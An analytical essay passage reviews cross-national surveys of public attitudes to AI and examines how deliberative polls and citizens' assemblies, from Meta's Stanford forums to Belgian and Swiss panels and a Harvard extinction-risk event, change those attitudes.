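Some AI developers make equally broad claims. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A poll of Americans can show whether they expect to benefit, but not whether Indians do, and no poll can show whether either group will. A company could also benefit people without their consent, for example by making everyone richer after taking a risk that most people would have refused.

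### The main surveys

Several surveys have put the same questions to people in many countries. The newest, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), used the polling firm Ipsos to survey 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries, including China and the United States. Most of its AI questions were about military uses, but one measured how strongly people agreed that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity.

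Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. A proposal aimed either to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

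Respondents compared proposals in pairs and chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals. Some pairs contained two proposals with the same aim, so these figures imply that people chose safety about 60% of the time when the aims differed. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each.

Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, reported Pew surveys from 25 countries, not including China. Across these countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned than excited ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy.

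*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people in 47 countries by University of Melbourne researchers, partly funded by the consulting firm KPMG. Across the whole sample, 42% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks and 32% thought the reverse. 70% said AI needed regulation.

Two long-running surveys also cover AI. The Ipsos AI Monitor mostly measures how people feel about products and services that use it. For the World Risk Poll, funded by the safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, Gallup has asked respondents whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In 2021, 39% of people worldwide said it would mostly help and 28% said it would mostly harm.

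| Survey | Countries and respondents | How people took part | How it combines countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jungherr and colleagues, January–March 2026 | 9 countries, 9,000 people | Online | Mostly separate results for each country |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025 | 7 countries, 14,239 people | Online | One pool in which countries count about equally |
| Ipsos AI Monitor, 2025 | 30 countries, about 23,000 people | Mostly online | Country average |
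| Poushter and colleagues, January–June 2025 | 25 countries, 33,356 people | By phone, face to face or through probability panels | Median country |
| Gillespie and colleagues, November 2024–January 2025 | 47 countries, 48,340 people | Online | Country average, in effect |
| World Risk Poll, 2021 | 121 countries, about 125,000 people | By phone or face to face | Population-weighted average |

None of the main questions in these surveys is about how fast AI should develop or whether anyone should halt it. Lundgren and Tallberg's question about choosing between safety and innovation comes closest, but someone could want safety rules without wanting slower development. Only the question about existential threats concerns catastrophe, and it does not measure how likely people think a catastrophe is or how much risk they would accept.

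### Counting countries or counting people

Suppose that 64% of people say AI is developing too fast in a country of 340 million, 30% say so in a country of 1,400 million, and 70% say so in a country of 10 million. In a country average, each country counts equally:

(64 + 30 + 70)/3 ≈ 55%

In a population-weighted average, each country counts in proportion to its population:

(340 × 64 + 1,400 × 30 + 10 × 70)/1,750 ≈ 37%

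In the median country, 64% of people say AI is developing too fast. All three figures are correct, but only the population-weighted average, 37%, is the share of all people who say this. The country average gives one person in the smallest country as much weight as 140 people in the largest. If the pollster had left out the smallest country, the country average would have fallen to 47%, while the population-weighted average would have barely changed.

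The way countries are averaged affects the headline finding. Melbourne Business School announced in *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) that more than half of people globally are unwilling to trust AI. This is based on Gillespie and colleagues' study, in which 54% were wary of trusting AI and 46% trusted it. Trust was 39% in the 30 countries with advanced economies and 57% in the 17 with emerging economies. Counting every country equally gives (30 × 39 + 17 × 57)/47 ≈ 46%, which matches the study's overall figure.

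But about four fifths of the people in the 47 countries live in the 17 emerging economies, which include China and India. Weighting the two groups by population raises trust to about 53%, which makes trust the majority view. This is a rough estimate because it still counts countries equally within each group. It isn't a figure for the world either, since the study leaves out about three billion people, including everyone in Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh. The word "unwilling" is also too strong, because the wary group includes people who were unsure.

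Pew's median has a similar effect. About two fifths of the people in Pew's 25 countries live in India, where only 19% were mainly concerned about AI. Weighted by population, the share who were mainly concerned would be about 29%, compared with the median of 34%. Pew says that it uses a median, which is a reasonable way to describe a typical country but does not measure the share of humanity that is concerned.

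### Whether poorer countries are more favourable

Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in advanced economies and were more likely to accept its use (84% versus 65%). People in India, China, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were the most consistently positive. However, some economies classed as emerging are richer than some classed as advanced. Average incomes in the Emirates, for example, are higher than in Greece or Latvia.

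The gap is much smaller in Pew's results. In the nine middle-income countries Pew surveyed, the median share who were mainly concerned was 31%, compared with 36% in the 16 richer countries. The median share mainly excited was about 16% in both groups. Brazil was among the most concerned countries at 48%, while rich countries such as South Korea, Israel and Japan were among the least concerned. The World Risk Poll results also don't divide simply by income. In 2019, about half of Latin Americans expected AI to do mostly harm, a higher share than in Europe.

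The surveys asked different questions, and someone can trust an AI system's answers while being concerned about the growing use of AI. They also reached different people. Pew interviewed people face to face in all nine middle-income countries, while Gillespie and colleagues worked online, and 51% of their respondents had a university education, far above the share among all adults in India or Nigeria. Pew found that people with less education were generally more concerned about AI than excited, and that people who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited. An online survey in a poorer country therefore tends to miss some of the people who are most worried.

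Gillespie and colleagues report that the gap remained after they adjusted for age and education, which makes it less likely that their educated samples created it. But the adjustment can only use answers from people who took the survey. A farm worker with little schooling who takes online surveys may not think like one who has never used the internet.

Weighting has the same limit, as Lundgren and Tallberg's Indian sample shows. Only 5% of the sample had a low level of education, so the survey company gave some of these people about 17 times the weight of an average respondent. Because the weights varied so much, the 2,060 Indian respondents provided about as much information as a simple random sample of 310. Indians' preference for safety over innovation was statistically significant without the weights but fell just short of significance with them.

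If half of a country's adults are offline and 30% of the rest say AI is developing too fast, the share among all adults could be from 15% to 65%. Only interviews with offline adults can narrow the range.

Many people in poorer countries have also heard little about AI. In Pew's survey, fewer than half of adults in India and Kenya had heard or read even a little about it. The share who had heard a lot tended to be higher in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.81 between that share and national income (a perfect straight-line relationship would be 1). About 26% of Indians gave none of the three answers about concern and excitement, compared with about 1% of South Koreans. Among Indians who did answer, 26% were mainly concerned and 22% mainly excited. India's low level of concern is therefore partly due to a lack of opinions rather than a favourable view.

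It is hard to predict how those opinions would change if people learned more about AI. Within countries, people who are constantly online have heard more about AI and are more excited about it. Yet people in the countries where AI is most widely known are, on the whole, slightly more concerned. Neither survey includes the poorest countries, such as Afghanistan or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so both leave out many of the people who know least about AI.

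The University of Melbourne's *Media and Events* page reports that only 30% of Australians thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, the lowest share in any of the 47 countries. This matters because the best evidence on how much AI risk people would accept comes from Australia, where half of respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for large benefits. People elsewhere who expect more from AI might find those benefits more believable, and fewer of them might refuse.

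### What Chinese respondents say

Surveys consistently find more optimism about AI in China than in the United States. In the 2024 Ipsos AI Monitor, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans said that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, only 9% of people in China expected AI to do mostly harm. Jungherr and colleagues asked people in nine countries to rate several possible benefits of AI from 1 to 7. The average rating was highest in China, at 5.24, compared with 4.55 in the United States.

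Chinese respondents expressed some concern about the dangers. They averaged 4.89, above the scale's midpoint of 4, on the statement that unchecked AI could pose existential threats. That was lower than the American average of 5.59 but close to the Italian average of 4.85, so it was not unusual. China stood out more on a statement about losing control over our lives as AI makes more decisions, averaging 4.20, compared with 5.27 in the United States and at least 4.74 in every other country.

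Lundgren and Tallberg's results are less clear. Chinese respondents leaned towards safety over innovation, but by so little that chance could explain it. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. Yet Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.59 out of 7. The two findings about China are compatible because regulation can aim to promote innovation, as half of the proposals in the experiment did.

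The high rating may also reflect a response style, meaning a habit of using rating scales in a particular way whatever the question. Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people in other countries did. Lundgren and Tallberg think this probably reflects how people use the scale, so they rely more on respondents' choices between two proposals, where someone who rates everything highly still has to pick one. A general tendency to agree can't explain the Chinese answers in Jungherr and colleagues' survey, though, because it would have raised agreement with statements about AI's risks as well as its benefits, and China had the lowest average on risks.

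Translation can cause differences too. Jungherr and colleagues wrote their questionnaire in German and had it translated into English, and from English into the other languages. Germans were asked whether they agreed that unchecked AI development *will* be an existential threat, while Britons were asked whether it *could* pose one. Agreement averaged 5.03 among Germans and 5.60 among Britons. The stronger claim is harder to agree with, so Germans may be more worried than the comparison suggests. Gillespie and colleagues had separate translators turn each version back into English, which can catch this kind of mistake.

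People in China also may not feel free to disagree with their government. In a list experiment, researchers ask people only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody has to reveal their view on any single statement. Half the sample sees an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages shows how many people agree with it. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) used this method in China and found much less support for the government than people expressed when asked directly.

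It is less clear how far political pressure affects answers about AI. Jungherr and colleagues' Chinese respondents gave their own country an average of 6.17 out of 7 for behaving responsibly in the world, and they may have been sincere, cautious or both. The government wants China to lead in AI, so calling for a halt would mean opposing official policy. People can agree that unchecked AI could be dangerous without opposing that policy, since officials talk about AI's risks themselves. Political pressure is therefore more of a reason to doubt a future Chinese poll on halting AI than the existing answers about danger.

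Chinese respondents also preferred national to international regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international regulation. This difference matters more than the small overall majority for international regulation, because a worldwide ban would need the cooperation of both China and the United States.

### Willingness to take risks

If people in some countries are more willing to take risks, they might be more relaxed about AI for that reason. The Global Preferences Survey is the best source for comparing willingness to take risks across countries. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk et al., 2018) reported its results for about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Respondents rated their own willingness to take risks and made a series of hypothetical choices between a gamble and a sure payment. The choices come close to measuring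 risk aversion as economists define it, but only for a person's own money.

People in Africa and the Middle East tended to be more willing to take risks than people in Western Europe. Attitudes to AI partly fit this pattern. Four of the six most positive countries in Gillespie and colleagues' study are in Africa or the Middle East, and Israel had the largest share of mainly excited people in Pew's study. But the other two are China and India, and the regional pattern does not explain why Australians are so much more concerned about AI than South Koreans.

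Changes over time are even harder to explain this way. Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed 17 of their countries in late 2022. In Brazil, the share who felt worried about AI rose from half to 75% in two years, and the share who thought its benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%. Brazilians' general willingness to take risks is unlikely to have changed that much in so short a time, so they had probably changed their minds about AI.

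Even a close match between national averages would not settle the question. Countries where people take more risks may also have younger populations or faster-growing economies. And even if support for AI were higher in countries with many risk-takers, it could come from the cautious people there. Most differences in attitude are between people in the same country. In Jungherr and colleagues' survey, only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries. To test the idea properly, a pollster would have to ask the same people about both gambles and AI.

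### Optimism, trust and growth

Expected benefits are a more promising explanation. They were the strongest predictor of support for military AI in Jungherr and colleagues' study, ahead of people's views on the use of military force. When the researchers accounted for these and other individual attitudes, the variation between countries fell by 48%. This suggests that countries differ partly because some have more people who are optimistic about AI. The result fits Weber and Hsee's finding that Chinese and American respondents differed mainly in how risky they thought the financial options were.

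More surprisingly, people who saw more danger in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may want their own country to have a powerful technology that its rivals are developing, or they may regard AI as important for good and ill. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, by contrast, people who considered AI risky had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. Someone could want both strict rules for AI at work and a strong army. So a public that sees great danger in AI will not necessarily be cautious about every use of it.

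Trust in government to regulate AI also varies greatly. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians and 72% of Israelis trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, and few people in either country were mainly concerned about it. In Greece, 22% trusted their country to do so and 47% were mainly concerned. Indonesia fits this pattern less well, since 74% trusted their country but concern was close to the median. Pew found that people who are enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Trust may make people enthusiastic, but those who see little danger in AI may also find it easy to believe that their government can handle it.

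Economic prospects might matter as well. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put less weight on safety because they want the growth that technology can bring. Jones's model predicts that poorer people should accept a higher risk for the same rate of growth, even if everyone is equally risk averse, because extra income does more for people who have little. Pew's results only partly fit this. Concern is high in Italy and Greece, whose economies have done badly for much of this century, and low in South Korea, which grew rich through technology. But Japan has also grown slowly for decades, and only 28% of Japanese people are mainly concerned. Brazilians are much poorer than Japanese people but much more worried.

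## Whether caution survives information and discussion

Even if the polls are accurate, one can object that most respondents know little about AI. In a 2025 survey of French-speaking Switzerland, reported in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 53% said they were not very or not at all familiar with it. A woman who has never used a chatbot may say AI is moving too fast because of a film or a headline. She might change her mind if she learned what AI can do for her or what would be lost by slowing it, or she might become more worried if she learned what some researchers fear.

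In the 1980s, the political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to deal with this problem. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), deliberative polling aims to find out what the public would think if people had a better opportunity to consider an issue.

### How a deliberative poll works

*DeliberationBench* (2026) describes five steps:

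1. The organisers poll a random, representative sample of the public on a set of policies.
2. They give the participants briefing materials that reviewers have checked for balance.
3. Participants discuss the issues in small groups.
4. They put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
5. The organisers repeat the poll and compare the answers.

Opinion may also change between the two polls for other reasons, such as the news. Organisers can allow for this with a control group that answers both polls but doesn't deliberate. Suppose the share who see AI as beneficial rises from 50% to 58% among participants and from 50% to 53% in the control group. The best estimate of the effect of deliberating is then the 8-point rise minus the control group's 3 points, or 5 points.

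South Korea used the method in 2017 to help decide whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. According to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), organisers polled the participants at the start, after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day session. Among those who took a side, the share who wanted to resume construction rose from 57% to 59% after the study materials and stayed there. Information and discussion barely changed the balance between the two sides on a technology that people dread. These figures leave out undecided participants, so they don't show how many people made up their minds.

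A citizens' assembly also recruits a cross-section of the public, but its members write recommendations together. More than 1,000 assemblies, juries and similar forums have taken place worldwide, according to demnext's *New Paper*. Members can propose ideas that pollsters might not have thought to offer, while participants in a deliberative poll choose among options the organisers wrote. However, a joint recommendation shows what the group could agree on, but not how many members held each view or changed their minds.

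Online dialogues are usually larger and less demanding. A French consultation on how AI could improve people's lives while limiting the risks, *Comment l'IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques*, attracted 33,922 participants by October 2025. They submitted 1,025 proposals and cast 102,236 votes, or about three each. This is a good way to collect ideas, but casting a few quick votes involves little deliberation.

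Some online dialogues measure changes in opinion. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), researchers asked people whether they supported a policy, had them evaluate each clause, and asked again. Support rose every time. Participants may have understood the policy better, or they may have grown attached to it after spending time on it. The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs the Global Dialogues series, writes in *Democracy and AI* that it combines deliberative methods with large-scale human evaluation of AI systems.

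### Forums on chatbots and agents

Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University has run several deliberative polls on AI, most of them with Facebook's owner, Meta. In the October 2023 poll, 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should interact with users, according to the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. Meta said in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that a majority in each country thought AI had had a positive impact and that this view became more common during the forum.

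The change in the United States was small. NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reported that 49.8% of the 393 American participants saw a positive impact before the forum and 54.4% did after it, a net increase of about 18 people.

The next forum, in October 2024, had nearly 900 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of 1,033 (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2025). The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compared the Meta forums of 2023, 2024 and 2025 and found that participants generally saw more positive effects of AI on their lives after deliberating. The measure combined three questions, about everyday life, work and personal life, and did not cover superintelligence.

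In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. However, they were open to these riskier uses if the agents had safeguards, such as needing the user's approval before completing an action. *People Shaping AI* lists Meta, Microsoft and four other companies as partners.

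### Two citizens' assemblies

The Belgian government held a citizens' panel on AI while it chaired the Council of the European Union in 2024. Sixty people, drawn by lot, met for three weekends between February and April. On the first day they saw demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in fields such as health, defence and the media. They then questioned experts, chose their own themes and wrote a common vision. Members filled in the same questionnaire at the start and end, rating each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) gives the average scores in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*.

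| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| AI will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 |

Nearly all members already thought AI was useful, so discovering its usefulness doesn't explain why they became more trusting. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated. They may also have felt warmer towards the subject after three weekends with helpful organisers. There was no control group, and the organisers warn that the figures apply only to the people who took part.

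The Swiss survey was the first stage of a citizens' assembly that the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held over four days in November 2025. Before the assembly, 37% of the 734 people surveyed felt positive about AI and its impact on society, and 31% felt negative. The organisers chose 40 of them as members. The 39 who completed the exit survey reported a more favourable view of AI on average than before, a statistically significant change. This assembly had no control group either.

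### An audience that came to hear a warning

Information can also make people more worried. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would cause human extinction. Nate Soares, its co-author, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then interviewed him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. The audience estimated, before and after the event, the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

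*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys. Of these, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved to a higher range and 6 to a lower one, and the average estimate rose by only 6 points. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the researchers treat as a rise from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the typical change, because the middle respondent moved up by one range and the ranges in the middle of the scale were 20 points wide.

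People who knew less about the subject were more likely to change their minds. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply moving toward the experts' view. The arguments may have been new to the newcomers, or the newcomers may have been less able to spot weaknesses in them.

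The study is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can raise the perceived risk of extinction among people who choose to attend. It can't show how the same hour would affect the public, because these respondents were already more concerned. Before the event, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. About half the audience is missing from the comparison, and people Soares didn't convince may have been less willing to fill in a second survey. Those who filled it in may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although they answered anonymously. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study, so both had a stake in the event's success.

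### Who writes the briefing

The Belgians watched demonstrations of AI at work and became less worried, whereas the Harvard audience heard an argument about extinction and became more worried. The groups differed in many other ways, so the comparison proves little, but it illustrates the most serious objection to deliberative exercises, that whoever chooses the information may determine the result.

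Organisers who want members to get to know the technology may favour its benefits without intending to, because they can demonstrate that AI reads medical scans well but can't demonstrate a catastrophe that hasn't happened. At the Swiss assembly, a professor from the centre that organised it gave the introductory talk, which covered AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects. Two members of parliament then discussed regulation, data security and digital sovereignty. The organisers' account of that day does not mention loss of control over AI, although 63% of the people surveyed beforehand were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

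Organisers can reply that academics and civil society groups reviewed the briefing for the November 2025 forum on agents for balance and accuracy, and that the Swiss members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Both are some evidence of fairness, but members can't easily notice an argument that nobody mentioned, and reviewers can only balance the answers to the question they are given. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions for the agents forum were how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Even a perfectly fair briefing on those questions wouldn't help anyone decide whether companies should build more powerful AI at all.

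The Belgian organisers tried to avoid this problem by letting members choose the themes and having experts respond. That gives the organisers less control, but members can't ask about a danger they have never heard of. A better check would be to randomly assign participants to different accurate briefings, some giving more space to benefits and others to catastrophic risks. If the groups reached similar opinions, we could be more confident that the briefing hadn't determined the result.

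### Who turns up

Critics also doubt that a few dozen or a few hundred people can represent billions. Size alone is less of a problem than it seems, because the margin of error depends very little on the size of the population. It is about 4 points for a simple random sample of 503 people, whether they are drawn from a city or the whole world, and about 15 points for a sample of 40. A small assembly therefore can't measure how common an opinion is, but it can show which arguments people find convincing.

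The larger problem is that most people decline to take part. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, and 177 (2.5%) said they were willing and available for all four days. Compared with everyone who answered the survey, these volunteers were more likely to have a university-level education (49% versus 44%) and less likely to place themselves on the far right of the political scale (7% versus 11%). The organisers partly corrected for this when they drew the final 40, but they couldn't correct for differences they hadn't measured, such as a greater interest in AI.

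For its 2023 forum with Meta, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) compared participants with the control group on age, education and initial attitudes. This comparison can show whether people who agree to deliberate think differently from people who only answer surveys, but not whether either group thinks like people who refuse both.

People who are cautious about AI may be more likely to stay away from forums on the subject if the forums themselves use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), researchers described either an AI-run or a human-run discussion to 1,850 Germans and asked how interested they would be in joining. The use of AI put people off more if they saw greater risks in it. The Stanford lab held its November 2025 forum on an AI-assisted platform, so it may have lost some of the cautious people it most needed to hear from.

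A worldwide exercise would need many more participants. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a proposal for partners in many places to hold local dialogues in a common format and combine the findings in a global report. The partners would still have to decide how much weight to give each country.

AI agents cannot yet take people's places in the discussion, though others hope they will. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had AI agents interview people and then argue for them in a debate about how to divide an AI safety budget. The 746 participants considered this fairer than giving their views to a single AI system, but most preferred to take part themselves. In simulations, agents also had more influence over the outcome when told to write longer messages or be less cooperative. *From Simulated Citizens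 to Simulated Deliberation* tested agents built from the records of real participants in the Korean poll, and they reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

### Whether participants still resemble the public

A group that is representative of the public at the start is no longer so after several days of studying AI. Stanford's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in the 2024 Meta forum used AI tools more afterwards than before. Regular users tend to be more favourable to AI, so some of the change in views in these exercises may come from participants becoming users.

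Defenders of deliberation reply that participants are supposed to change. A deliberative poll is better than an ordinary one for finding out whether voters' opposition to a new AI system rests on a misunderstanding, because it shows what happens when people learn more. But a minister who wants to know whether voters will punish her for allowing the system needs an ordinary poll, because those voters won't have taken part in the deliberation.

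This reply works only if the arguments are what change people's minds. Anthis and colleagues cite many critics who say that real discussions favour speakers with more power, status and information. One Belgian member abstained from a vote because he felt he had very little ability to take part in the debate. Trained facilitators can share out speaking time, and a private questionnaire at the end lets people disagree with the most vocal participants. Neither prevents confident speakers from influencing what others believe.

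### Less worry, but not fewer rules

In the exercises on everyday uses of AI, information and discussion seem to have made people less worried without convincing them that AI needs no oversight. The Belgian panel's first message was that AI must help people without replacing them. Members warned of lost pay and rising unemployment, even though their average agreement that AI threatens employment had fallen to 1.5 out of 5. They may have come to think that governments and employers could manage the danger. Participants in the forum on agents reasoned similarly when they accepted riskier uses on condition that users kept control.

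The Swiss members came closest to discussing pace. They wrote that AI is developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and called on the authorities to act without delay. They wanted a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They did not propose slowing AI development, and they also asked for more research funding. So people who say AI is moving too fast may want faster government action rather than slower development. But 70% of the people surveyed beforehand already wanted the authorities to regulate AI strictly, so we can't attribute the demand for regulation to the discussion.

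There is much less evidence on the most advanced AI. The before-and-after results from Belgium, Switzerland and the Meta forums cover trust, worry and usefulness, not the pace of development or the chance of a catastrophe. The Harvard study measured perceived risk, but with an unrepresentative audience and one main speaker.

A deliberative poll could fill this gap by asking the Future of Life Institute's question about how superhuman AI should be developed. The organisers would need a random sample, a control group, and speakers who disagree about both the dangers and the benefits. If the 64% who wanted to hold superhuman AI back or never build it shrank to a minority, that would be good evidence that their caution depended on a lack of information. If most of them kept their answer after hearing the best case against it, critics could no longer dismiss their caution as uninformed.
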